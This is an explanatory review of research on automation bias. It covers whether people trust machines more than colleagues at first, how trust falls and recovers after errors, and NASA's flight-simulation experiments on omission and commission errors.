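# Automation bias, initial trust in machines and people, and the loss of trust after errors

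## The claims and the terms they use

Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists studying computerised cockpits named it in the 1990s, and researchers have since looked for it in hospitals, cars, air defence and the use of chatbots. It is usually presented with two related claims: that people trust machines from the start but trust other people only once they have proved competent, and that people lose trust in a machine after one mistake they would forgive in a person. Automation bias is well documented, but these comparisons between machines and people are much less well supported, and several recent studies suggest the opposite.

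Suppose a hospital pharmacist is preparing an antibiotic for a child who weighs 44 pounds, or 20 kilograms. At 15 milligrams per kilogram, the right dose is 300 milligrams. On Monday the pharmacy's software treats the 44 as kilograms and displays 660 milligrams. The pharmacist measures out that dose and spots the mistake just before it leaves the room. On Thursday a colleague makes the same mistake for another child of the same weight, and the pharmacist again catches it late. According to the standard account, the pharmacist trusts the software more than the colleague at first. Although the error and the danger are the same both times, trust in the software then falls sharply, while trust in the colleague hardly changes.

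*Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) gives perhaps the clearest statement of this account. According to the paper, people are wary of strangers at first and watch what they do, and the trust they build this way can survive evidence against it. But people tend to assume that machines perform almost perfectly (the "perfect automation schema"), and once an error occurs, "such blind faith in automation is lost". Unlike the popular version, the paper allows that people trust strangers at once when they have something to gain by it, and that a machine can regain trust by performing well. The evidence it cites that trust falls quickly after mistakes in industrial work covers human coworkers as well as machines.

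The account packs together four claims:

1. Machines start with more trust than people do.
2. People follow machines without checking.
3. One error costs a machine more trust than the same error costs a person.
4. Lost trust in a machine is harder to regain than lost trust in a person.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. A busy pharmacist may measure out whatever dose the software shows without trusting it more than a colleague. A machine could start with less trust than a person and still lose more of it after an error. Trust could also collapse and then recover within days.

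The four claims also need different evidence. A researcher can test whether people follow a machine without checking by giving the machine to only some participants and comparing the two groups' mistakes. The other three claims compare machines with people, so testing them requires a human adviser who does the same task and makes the same errors as the machine. Much of the confusion in this field comes from using results from the first kind of experiment to settle the comparisons.

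### What the words mean

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help ..." when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine, which makes it possible to compare trust in the two. The pharmacist trusts the software if they expect its dose to be right, knowing that a child will suffer if it is wrong.

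Reliance is behaviour, such as a pharmacist measuring out the dose that the software shows on the screen. Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often get in the way, as when an operator trusts a machine but has no time to switch it on, or finds that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a machine they don't trust. A pharmacist who stops trusting the software on Monday may still use it on Tuesday because the ward is short of staff. Trust measured by a questionnaire can therefore differ from reliance recorded in a log, even when both measurements are accurate.

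Initial trust is trust held before seeing the agent perform, such as the pharmacist's confidence in the software on the morning of its installation. Learned trust comes from experience with that agent, such as the same pharmacist's confidence after five hundred correct doses, or after the 660. *Trust in automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015), a review of 127 experiments, distinguishes learned trust from two other layers: dispositional trust, a person's general readiness to trust machines, and situational trust, which shifts with conditions such as workload. Initial trust also depends partly on experience with other machines and people. Someone who has used four dosing programs judges the fifth partly by them, and everyone draws on a lifetime of dealing with colleagues.

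Calibration is the match between how much someone trusts an agent and how reliable it is. A pharmacist who expects the software to be right 99 times in 100 is well calibrated if it is right that often. Lee and See call trust that exceeds reliability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also separate calibration from resolution, which is how precisely someone's trust reflects differences in ability. Someone who gives nearly the same trust score to a program that is right 70% of the time and one that is right 99% of the time has poor resolution, even if one of the scores is accurate.

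Reliance on automation can go wrong in two ways, which Parasuraman and Riley described in 1997 as misuse, or overreliance on automation, and disuse, or neglect of it. Lee and See give a real case of misuse in which the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a malfunctioning navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. Their example of disuse is that some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

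People who dislike no machine may still disuse one. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, which designers make more likely when they overlook how rare the danger is. Suppose a warning system screens 10,000 prescriptions, of which 10 are dangerous. It flags all 10, but also 1% of the 9,990 safe ones, which makes about 100 false alarms. Only about one alarm in eleven is then real. A pharmacist who starts dismissing the alarms is right that most are false, but will eventually dismiss a real one.

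The last two terms name the errors that automation bias produces. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. For example, the software does not flag an allergy, and the pharmacist, who would normally have read the notes, doesn't open them. A commission error, such as measuring out the 660 milligrams, is following a machine's directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it.

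That definition of commission errors covers both a pharmacist who never looks at the weight chart and one who looks, sees 20 kilograms, and follows the screen anyway. The first may not have looked because of haste or a crowded shift. The second is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by trusting a machine too much, but a count of commission errors doesn't distinguish between the two.

Definitions of automation bias vary in the same way. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), defined it as omission and commission errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and a user may take one without thinking highly of the machine, simply because they are busy. Being busy can also lead to complacency, a related term for poor monitoring of an automated system. Parasuraman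 and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

### A larger fall and a lower level

The claim that people lose more trust in a machine than in a person after the same error is about how far trust falls, and people may still trust the machine more afterwards. Suppose people rate their trust from 0 to 100, and after the same error their trust in the machine falls from 90 to 75 while their trust in the person falls from 70 to 65. Trust in the machine has fallen three times as much, 15 points against 5, but it is still 10 points higher.

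The arithmetic is that the machine's lead after the error equals its lead before, minus the extra trust it lost. Here that is 20 − (15 − 5) = 10. For the person to come out ahead, the machine's extra loss has to exceed its head start. Three invented cases show how the results can combine:

| Case | Machine | Person | Larger fall | More trusted after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's lead survives | 90 to 75 | 70 to 65 | Machine | Machine |
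| The machine's lead disappears | 90 to 60 | 70 to 65 | Machine | Person |
| The machine starts behind | 60 to 55 | 75 to 65 | Person | Person |

Testing whether a machine loses an initial lead in trust over a human adviser requires ratings of both advisers before and after an error. If trust is measured only after the error, there is no way to know whether the machine ever had a lead. Reporting only how far trust fell leaves it unclear whether the machine kept its lead.

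Even then, a larger fall in trust may not mean that people judged the machine more harshly. Suppose that after an error by either a machine or a person, people lower their rating a quarter of the way towards 30. A machine rated 90 then loses 15 points and a person rated 70 loses 10, though the same rule applied to both. So if machines do start with more trust, that alone may explain some of their extra loss. To measure harshness, an experimenter has to start both advisers at the same level of trust or adjust for the difference.

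A fall in trust can also be justified. If the ratings stand for the expected percentage of correct answers, and the machine is right 75% of the time, then a person whose rating drops from 90 to 75 has become better calibrated. A person who lowers their rating of a colleague only from 70 to 65, when the colleague is right half the time, still trusts the colleague too much.

Recovery is similarly ambiguous. Suppose that after ten correct doses, trust in the machine has risen from 75 to 85 and trust in the person from 65 to 70. Trust in the machine has regained more points, but only trust in the person is back to its starting score. When Lucas and colleagues write that an error may end any chance of trusting a machine "to that extent again", they mean a return to the original level. Trust in a machine could fall short of that level even while recovering faster than trust in any human colleague.

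### From the cockpit to the AI Act

Research on these questions developed around aircraft in the 1980s and 1990s. Investigators had blamed many accidents on human error, so the aviation industry and US safety agencies pushed for more automation. Flight computers took over fuel-efficient routing, navigation and fault detection. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) drew up guidelines for NASA on designing such systems around pilots. Skitka and the NASA researcher Kathleen Mosier worried that aids meant to remove human errors would create new ones, and they tested this with simulated flight tasks.

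The pilots and students in that research usually had gauges to check the machine against. A person who asks a language model for a summary of the case law often has no such reference and has to look up every citation to check it. Lucas and colleagues mention ChatGPT users who trusted its output and only later found that it contained made-up references. Misplaced trust can have much more serious consequences. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats the bias as a cause of obvious errors by otherwise knowledgeable users, with case studies from Tesla's driver assistance, airliners and military air defence.

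The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, lists automation bias among the risks that AI poses to human autonomy. It draws on older research in aviation and monitoring tasks, where people both overlooked problems that a machine had failed to flag and acted on its wrong advice. It adds that evidence from tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025, and that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

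The main example in this part of the assessment is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct the system's wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, and also when they had more favourable attitudes to AI. The effect of effort can be explained by people taking a shortcut, without any special trust in machines. The result about attitudes does seem to reflect trust, but attitudes weren't randomly assigned, so it is a correlation that some other trait of AI enthusiasts could explain. This evidence supports the claim that people follow machines without checking. None of it compares AI advice with a colleague's, so it neither strengthens nor weakens the claims that compare machines with people.

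The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, explicitly names automation bias. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the company that provides such a system must supply it in a form that enables human overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

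Awareness is a modest requirement, since the pharmacist could know all about automation bias and still be rushed by the queue at the window. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. Bengio and colleagues mention measures aimed more directly at behaviour, including greater accountability for decisions and "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff depend too much on an AI system.

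Article 14 does not apply yet. The original start dates were August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Most high-risk systems put on the market before those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

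## Theories of why trust in machines and people may develop differently

In the standard account, trust in a machine starts high and breaks easily, while trust in a colleague starts low and lasts. This difference needs an explanation. Most later theories build on Lee and See's, which begins with what a person knows about the agent they might trust.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort that knowledge into three kinds. Performance is what the machine does, including how often it has been right. Process is how it works, and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it. The pharmacist might trust the dosing software because it has produced five hundred correct doses, because it multiplies the patient's weight by the dose per kilogram as the pharmacist would, or because its makers designed it to prevent dosing errors.

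These three match the ability, integrity and benevolence that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman described in 1995 as the grounds for trusting a person. A colleague has ability if they get doses right, integrity if they keep to principles such as never skipping a second check, and benevolence if they mean well. Benevolence is hard to apply to software, which has no intentions of its own. Lee and See argue that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, so knowing its purpose can partly substitute for knowing a colleague's motives. Lucas and colleagues accept this but warn that users tend to assume a good purpose even when the developers had selfish or malicious ones.

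People also infer one kind of knowledge from another. After five hundred correct doses, the pharmacist may conclude that the software's method is sound without ever having seen it. According to Lee and See, trust can be quite stable when it rests on several grounds and fragile when it rests on only one. Citing research on close relationships, they add that trust based on an agent's motives is less fragile than trust based only on its reliability. A colleague who gets a dose wrong may still care about patients. If the pharmacist trusted the software only because it had never been wrong, the wrong dose of 660 milligrams removes the whole basis of that trust.

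### Which kind of trust comes first

The idea that trust develops in a fixed order comes from research on couples. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna argued in 1985 that partners first learn to predict each other, then come to see each other as dependable, and only later develop faith, a general confidence that the other person will come through. In 1988 Zuboff described a similar sequence among workers adapting to new technology, from trial and error to understanding and then to a leap of faith.

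*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* describes Muir's 1987 model as the first study to centre explicitly on trust in automation. Muir expected trust in machines to go through the same stages as trust in people. But when Muir and Moray tested this in 1996, they found the opposite order, with faith mattering early, then dependability, then predictability. This happened because the operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before they saw it do anything.

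Lee and See conclude that the stages are not really stages, and that trust rests on whatever information a person has at the time. A new machine usually comes with a manual and no track record, whereas people can often watch a new acquaintance for a while before learning much about their motives. Lee and See say this is not a fundamental difference between trust in machines and trust in people. They also cite an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), whose participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over a pump to an automatic controller or to a supposed other operator, which was really the same controller. In both cases, trust developed similarly and dropped quickly when performance got worse.

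Lucas and colleagues make the stronger claim that people trust machines faster than they trust other people because a machine's purpose is usually more obvious. The machine's behaviour then begins to compete with its purpose as the basis of trust. Trust in people is based first on their behaviour, then on consistency that observers read as integrity, and finally, in a mature relationship, on faith. Lucas and colleagues credit this contrast to Lee and See, who had explained it by the information people happen to have. The two versions lead to different predictions. If Lee and See are right, an experimenter could reverse the order by giving participants a glowing reference for a colleague and no description of the machine.

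Trust is even less likely to develop in a fixed order with language models, because a user can ask one what it is for and see how it performs within the same minute. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that open-ended conversation might improve the calibration of trust, by revealing more about an adviser's competence, or worsen it through rhetoric and appeals to authority. How people adjust their trust over repeated conversations is still unknown.

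Another difficulty for the theory is that faith in a machine's purpose can't explain why one error would damage trust so much. If people first trust a machine because of its purpose, and trust in an agent's motives is more durable, then early trust in machines should survive a mistake. The 660-milligram error, for example, is not evidence that anyone designed the software to harm children. To explain the damage, the standard account also needs a belief about the machine's performance, which the perfect automation schema provides.

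### Strangers whom people trust at once

A well-known rival view is that people can trust each other from the start, contrary to the other half of the account, in which people must earn trust by proving themselves. In 1996 Meyerson, Weick and Kramer described "swift trust" in temporary groups, whose members have to rely on each other before they have time to learn whether they should. In 1998 McKnight, Cummings and Chervany attributed the high trust often found between people who have just met to factors including a general disposition to trust, institutional safeguards such as contracts and regulations, and quick judgements based on a stranger's reputation or group membership.

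Most strangers at work have a role that gives people a reason to trust them. Lee and See's example is engineers, whom people trust because of the education and regulation behind the role, regardless of what they know about the particular engineer. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, list profession, cultural background and reputation among the cues people use to judge strangers. A licensed pharmacist gets a good deal of trust on the first morning of a new job. An experiment that sets a "dosing program" against "another participant" therefore compares a specialist with someone who has no known expertise, and any difference in trust may be due more to their roles than to one of them being a machine.

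Dreslin and Baweja, in *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda*, argue that swift trust may come more easily with people, because everyone has had years of practice with human teammates and many have had little with AI. They offer two other reasons why people might trust machines less. People may readily blame a computer, because they expect it to be right or because blaming it relieves their own guilt. A computer also has no stake in the outcome, a point they take from a review by Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust*.

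The evidence for this is thin. Dreslin and Baweja found only three experiments that met their criteria, and added 46 comments that eight employees of their laboratory had made about a language model's answers. They also use inexperience to explain two opposite behaviours, being slow to trust machines and accepting bad advice blindly. Still, their paper shows how easily the standard account can be reversed, since familiarity could increase trust in people as plausibly as novelty could increase trust in machines.

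Other research gives reasons to expect little difference between trust in machines and trust in people. Li and colleagues describe the "computers are social actors" view, which holds that people unintentionally apply social norms and stereotypes to computers. For example, people apply gender stereotypes to a computer simply because it has a male or female voice. Li and colleagues also describe a "machine heuristic", a tendency to see automation as safer and more trustworthy than people, which some individuals apply much more often than others. If so, an average level of initial trust in machines could hide large differences between individuals.

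### The perfect automation schema

A schema is a set of expectations a person already has about a kind of thing. According to the theory of the perfect automation schema, people who have no experience with a machine rely on a stereotype of machines as nearly faultless. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, call this expectation the "bias toward automation". Because users expect hardly any mistakes, a mistake by the machine stands out and they give it too much attention, as *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human’s trustworthiness* describes. Their trust drops steeply, and they may stop using the machine. They lose less trust in a human partner who makes the same mistake, because they didn't expect a person to be perfect.

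*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), a paper on spacecraft automation, mentions a pilot who thought pilots would probably switch a system off after it made one mistake.

An unexpected error is certainly a reason to trust a machine less, but it is doubtful that this explains a steep drop in trust. Some definitions of the perfect automation schema leave the drop unexplained. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues (2023), in *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale*, describe the schema as high initial expectations together with low forgiveness after a failure. This combination may be useful to measure, but it can't explain why people forgive machines less, because low forgiveness is already part of the definition.

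A better candidate explanation is the all-or-none belief that a machine either works properly or is broken. The questionnaire in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* separates this belief from high expectations. People may not actually hold the schema, as *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2024) notes that recent research contradicts the earlier evidence for it. But we can still work out how each belief would affect trust if people reasoned correctly from it.

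### How far trust should fall after one error

Trust can be treated simply as an expected rate of correct answers, which rises or falls with experience. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021) describes the usual model of this, a beta distribution, which is a curve that spreads a person's belief over all possible success rates from 0 to 1. Its shape depends on two numbers, α and β, which act like counts of successes and failures from before the person has seen any answers. After *s* successes and *f* failures, these become α + *s* and β + *f*, and the expected reliability is the share of successes in the total.

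Let *m* be the expected reliability at the start, and *n* the weight of the initial belief, measured in observations. Then α = *mn*, and after one error:

new expected reliability = *mn* / (*n* + 1)

fall = *m* − *mn* / (*n* + 1) = *m* / (*n* + 1)

Dzindolet and colleagues report that participants in one experiment expected a success rate of 93% from an automated aid and 77% from a human aid. If each of these starting beliefs weighs as much as 20 observations, one error lowers the machine's expected success rate from 18.6 out of 20 to 18.6 out of 21, or 88.6%. It lowers the person's from 15.4 out of 20 to 15.4 out of 21, or 73.3%.

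The machine loses more, 4.4 points against 3.7, but is still 15 points ahead. It stays ahead after further errors as long as both advisers make the same number, because each error shrinks both scores by the same proportion. High expectations alone make the fall slightly larger but don't cause anything close to a collapse.

An error could reduce trust more when the initial belief is weakly held. If the pharmacist's opinion of the machine carries the weight of only 3 observations, because it comes from a brochure, one error lowers it from 93% to just under 70%. That is below the person's 73.3%, even if the pharmacist judges machines no more harshly than people. The effect here depends on how firmly people hold their first opinion, which a rating of initial trust doesn't measure.

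The same model also shows why a bad outcome may count for more than a good one. With a weight of 20, a correct answer raises the machine's score by a third of a point, while an error lowers it by about 13 times as much. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) discusses experiments in which automation failures changed trust considerably more than successes did. This difference need not be a bias, because people who expect success learn little from seeing it. To detect a bias, a researcher has to estimate how heavily each person counts failures and successes. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) does this by adding separate weights for the two to the beta model.

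Suppose instead that the user holds an all-or-none belief about the machine. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (2023) treats people as Bayesian reasoners who are unsure what kind of agent they face and update their beliefs as they watch it. Say there are only two kinds of machine, a sound one that is right 99% of the time and a broken one that is right 50% of the time. A user who expects 93% accuracy overall must then think there is about an 88% chance that this machine is sound.

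If 1,000 such machines each answer one question, about 878 are sound and make 9 errors between them, while the other 122 are broken and make 61. Only 9 of the 70 machines that made an error are sound, so an error lowers the chance that a machine is sound from 88% to about 13%. The user should then expect that machine to be right only about 56% of the time.

This is the collapse that the standard account describes, and it starts from the same 93%. The same reasoning applies to people. If a user thinks a colleague is either competent and right 85% of the time, or incompetent and right 50% of the time, the odds can be set so that the user again expects 77% accuracy overall. One error then lowers that estimate to about 68%. The fall is smaller because competent people make mistakes fairly often, so one mistake is weak evidence of incompetence. High expectations do matter, but only when they come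 with an all-or-none belief.

| Belief held before the error | Expected reliability before | After one error | Correct answers needed to regain the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, one success rate, weight of 20 | 93% | 88.6% | 14 |
| Person, one success rate, weight of 20 | 77% | 73.3% | 4 |
| Machine, sound (99%) or broken (50%) | 93% | 56% | 6 |
| Person, competent (85%) or hopeless (50%) | 77% | 68% | 3 |

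The last column fits the standard account less well. Under the all-or-none belief, trust in the machine collapses but recovers after six correct answers, because a machine that is right only half the time would rarely get six in a row right. Under the milder model, recovery takes 14 correct answers. The belief that best explains a steep fall in trust therefore also predicts a quick recovery, whereas the standard account holds only if trust falls steeply and stays low.

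Lee and See describe one way trust might stay low after it falls. People who stop using a machine may no longer see it succeed, so their trust stays low for lack of evidence, even if they are willing to forgive errors. This problem is worst with machines that act, such as pump controllers, because operators can't watch one work without handing over control. A machine that only gives advice can regain the trust even of someone who ignores its suggestions, because they still appear on the screen.

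A steep fall in trust is rational if errors come from a lasting fault. Lee and See distinguish acute failures, after which a machine returns to normal, from chronic ones such as a software bug. If a bug makes the pharmacy's software read pounds as kilograms, the pharmacist would be right to treat it differently from a colleague who made the same slip. The software will repeat the error for the next child whose weight someone enters in pounds, but the colleague may never do so.

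The loss of trust and its recovery also depend on how inaccurate a faulty machine is. If a faulty machine were right 90% of the time, the same starting expectation of 93% would fall only to about 90% after one error, and recovery would take 25 correct answers.

But a lasting fault may affect only part of what a machine does. The sensible response to the pounds error is to check every weight entered in pounds and keep trusting the software's unrelated allergy warnings. Likewise, in the studies that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller didn't reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. These operators don't seem to have believed that a machine is either perfect or useless.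 They seem to have cared more about whether they could predict the next error.

The kind of error may matter for the same reason. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) compared decision aids that made mistakes on different cases, and people found the aids with human-like mistakes more predictable, accurate and useful. The paper suggests that mistakes no person would make may seem egregious and reduce trust more. If so, part of people's apparent intolerance of machines is a reaction to strange mistakes, and they might lose just as much trust in a person who made equally strange ones.

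### Following a machine without trusting it more than a person

These theories are all about trust, but automation bias is a behavior. Mosier and Skitka proposed three explanations for it in 1996, and Dzindolet and colleagues built their framework around those explanations.

One theory is that people accept a machine's answer to save the effort of checking it. Dzindolet and colleagues expect people to use a human aid's answers in the same way. They warn readers not to confuse this effort-saving "automation bias" with their "bias toward automation", the expectation that machines will outperform people. Someone could easily have either bias without the other.

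They support the effort explanation with two sets of experiments. In both, students looked at slides of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. When students saw the verdict of an automated "contrast detector" before deciding, they erred on 27% of the slides that the detector got wrong and on 13% of those it got right, so they followed bad advice more often than they ignored good advice. In the other experiments, students saw the verdict only after deciding, and later chose whether a reward would depend on their own answers or the detector's. Even among those who had learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81% chose their own answers.

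This fits the idea that people rely on a machine when its answer comes in time to save them some thinking. But the tasks also differed, since people answered each slide in one experiment and bet on their own record in the other. People may bet on themselves for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Some students said they felt obliged to earn the reward through their own work, more of them with a human aid (24) than with an automated one (9).

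Mosier and Skitka's authority explanation is that people defer to the machine because they think it knows better. None of their other explanations requires a high opinion of the machine, so only this one links automation bias to the claim that people initially trust machines more than they trust other people.

Finally, people may make less effort because they share responsibility with the machine, as members of a group do when they leave work to each other. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an experiment in which people in groups of nine thought of fewer uses for a knife than people working alone. The groups showed no such drop when the object was a detached doorknob, a harder task on which every contribution seemed to count. By the same reasoning, operators who think the machine is better than they are will feel dispensable and try less hard. Tiredness, boredom and other work should reduce their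 effort further, while high stakes should increase it.

Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that misuse might not exist among soldiers in combat, and mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had switched their automated systems off. That seems too strong, since the crew of the *Royal Majesty* also had a great deal at stake and still followed a broken navigation system for a day. Lee and See suggest that operators may see themselves as ultimately responsible for what a machine does, but see responsibility as shared when they work with another person. If so, this explanation predicts more slacking with a colleague than with a machine.

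Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people judge an automated aid by comparing how reliable they think it is with how reliable they think they are. The result of this comparison is the aid's "perceived utility". People tend to overrate their own ability, so they may reject an aid that would have helped them. Making an aid more reliable won't lead people to use it more unless they come to think it is better than they are.

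This comparison can turn a small loss of trust into a complete change of behaviour. In the milder model, one error lowers the pharmacist's trust in the machine from 93% to 88.6%. If the pharmacist believes their own calculations are right 90% of the time, they will rely on the machine before the error and stop using it afterwards. An error by a colleague lowers trust in the colleague from 77% to 73.3%, but both figures are below 90%, so the pharmacist doesn't defer to the colleague before or after the error. In a log of who relied on whom, the pharmacist would abandon the machine after one error and treat the colleague as before, even though they still trust the machine more.

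## Laboratory experiments with and without an automated aid

People overlook warnings and press wrong buttons even without an automated aid, so measuring automation bias requires a comparison group that has no aid. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known experiment of this kind with NASA funding in the 1990s. Students with an aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without one. Summaries often leave out that the students with the aid did better over the whole session.

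### The simulated flights

Skitka's report describes a computer task for 80 students, loosely modelled on flying an airliner. In one part of the screen, students used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol for their aircraft, which took most of their attention. In another part, the aircraft crossed a map, and students had to press one of two buttons whenever it passed a red or blue triangle, as if radioing in its position. A third part showed gauges that occasionally strayed into a red zone. Students had to press a gauge's own button if it alone was in the red, or a reset button if three were in the red at once. The gauges went back to normal after ten seconds, so a student who wasn't looking could miss the event.

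Half the students also had an automated monitor, which announced events and recommended a button to press. The eight flights, each a little more than eight minutes long, included 100 events in total. The monitor handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a recommendation that the gauges or the map contradicted for another six. The researchers warned these students that the monitor could fail in both ways and told them that the other instruments were always right. When asked afterwards, all of them remembered that the instruments were accurate, and only 3 out of 40 described the monitor as perfectly reliable.

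The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while the unaided students missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, even though the correct information was on the same screen and they knew which source to believe. Only one aided student followed none of the wrong recommendations, and 23% followed all six.

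The report's text also says that aided students got 65% of the unannounced events right, but missing 2.44 out of six means getting 59% right. Aviation Today's account of the 1999 journal article from the study says that students missed 41% of these events, which agrees with 59%, and followed about 65% of the false prompts, which agrees with 3.92 out of six. The report seems to have used the percentage of false prompts followed as the percentage of unannounced events students got right. The abstract in the library record of Skitka's report repeats the mistake.

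### Why the aided students still did better

Here is how the average student in each group did on all 100 events. The report doesn't give the unaided group's score on the six events with wrong recommendations, but it follows from the other figures by subtraction.

| Events | Number | Correct with the monitor | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor was right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| The monitor was silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
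| The monitor was wrong | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the monitor's help, students gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events, but they gave about 6 fewer when it failed. The abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) mentions only that unaided participants did better on a monitoring task, so someone who read only the abstract would conclude that the monitor had made students worse at the job.

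A student who always followed the monitor's recommendation without looking at the instruments would have got 88 events right, more than the unaided students and almost as many as the aided ones. If the aided students had handled the monitor's twelve failures as well as the unaided students did, they would have scored about 95. By this measure, automation bias lowered their score by about six points, though they still scored five points higher than the unaided students.

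Having the monitor raised students' accuracy by about 13 percentage points on events it got right and lowered their accuracy by about 52 points on events it got wrong. If students relied just as much on a worse monitor, it would stop helping once it failed on about one event in five. They might rely on it less, though, which would change that threshold. This calculation also counts all events equally, which suits a laboratory better than a cockpit, where missing one engine fire can matter more than answering eleven radio calls promptly.

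Students in the unaided group responded to 97% of the six events that the monitor would have missed, but got only 82% of the ordinary events right, although nothing on their screens distinguished the two kinds. The scoring may be part of the reason, because pressing any button counted as noticing one of the six events, whereas an ordinary event needed the right button. The researchers scored both groups this way, so the scoring doesn't explain the gap between the groups.

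### What the students thought of the monitor

The aided students underrated the monitor. They estimated that it announced 81% of events and that its recommendations were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94% for both. They still followed two-thirds of its bad advice, which seems to count against the idea that automation bias comes from a belief in nearly perfect machines. But the estimates don't show what people assume about an unfamiliar machine, because the researchers had warned the students at the start, and the students gave their estimates after the session, when they had already seen some failures.

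The results give more support to Mosier and Skitka's suggestion that people share responsibility with a machine. Students who agreed that the monitor let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). The evidence that people were saving effort is more mixed. The aided students may have saved some by not checking the gauges, but they found the task as difficult as the unaided students did, reported trying as hard, and were no better at tracking the target.

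Students who thought the monitor failed more often seem to have made fewer errors. The report states the reverse, that students who thought the monitor most reliable made the fewest errors, and calls this "somewhat contradictory". However, its table shows negative correlations between errors and the share of events on which students thought the monitor had failed. Distrust may have led students to check the monitor. But students who check also catch more failures, which alone would lead them to rate it lower.

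### A second person, a prompt and a warning

Airliners have two pilots, and the hope is that one will catch what the other misses. Skitka's team tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped watch the instruments and worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Everyone had the monitor, which again missed six events and gave six wrong recommendations.

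The pairs did no better than the students working alone, and the published version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), reports the same result. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong recommendations. Two people may each have watched less carefully because the other was there, as people in groups often do. The multiplication also gave the second student a good reason to look away, so a co-pilot whose only job was to check might still have helped.

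For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every recommendation, but this made no difference. The researchers also varied the training. They told one group that they could check the monitor against the instruments, and another that they must. A third group was also told to check, and learned about the two kinds of error and how to prevent them. On average, the first group followed 3.84 of the six wrong recommendations, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group's improvement was statistically reliable.

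Learning about automation bias cut students' commission errors by about a third, though they still followed 43% of the bad advice. It had no effect on omission errors, perhaps because people have nothing to prompt them to remember their training when the aid fails to alert them, as they do when it gives a wrong recommendation. Under the AI Act, providers are meant to encourage awareness of automation bias, which could likewise help overseers question a system's output but not notice what is missing from it.

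### Not looking, or looking and disbelieving

Skitka's team gave 200 other students written scenarios in which both sources were visible, to find out whether students made commission errors because they never looked at the gauges or because they disbelieved them. In one scenario, 70 students imagined that they were flying a plane, heard a bang and smelled smoke. The flight computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was fine and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the distance to the nearest airport and the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges.

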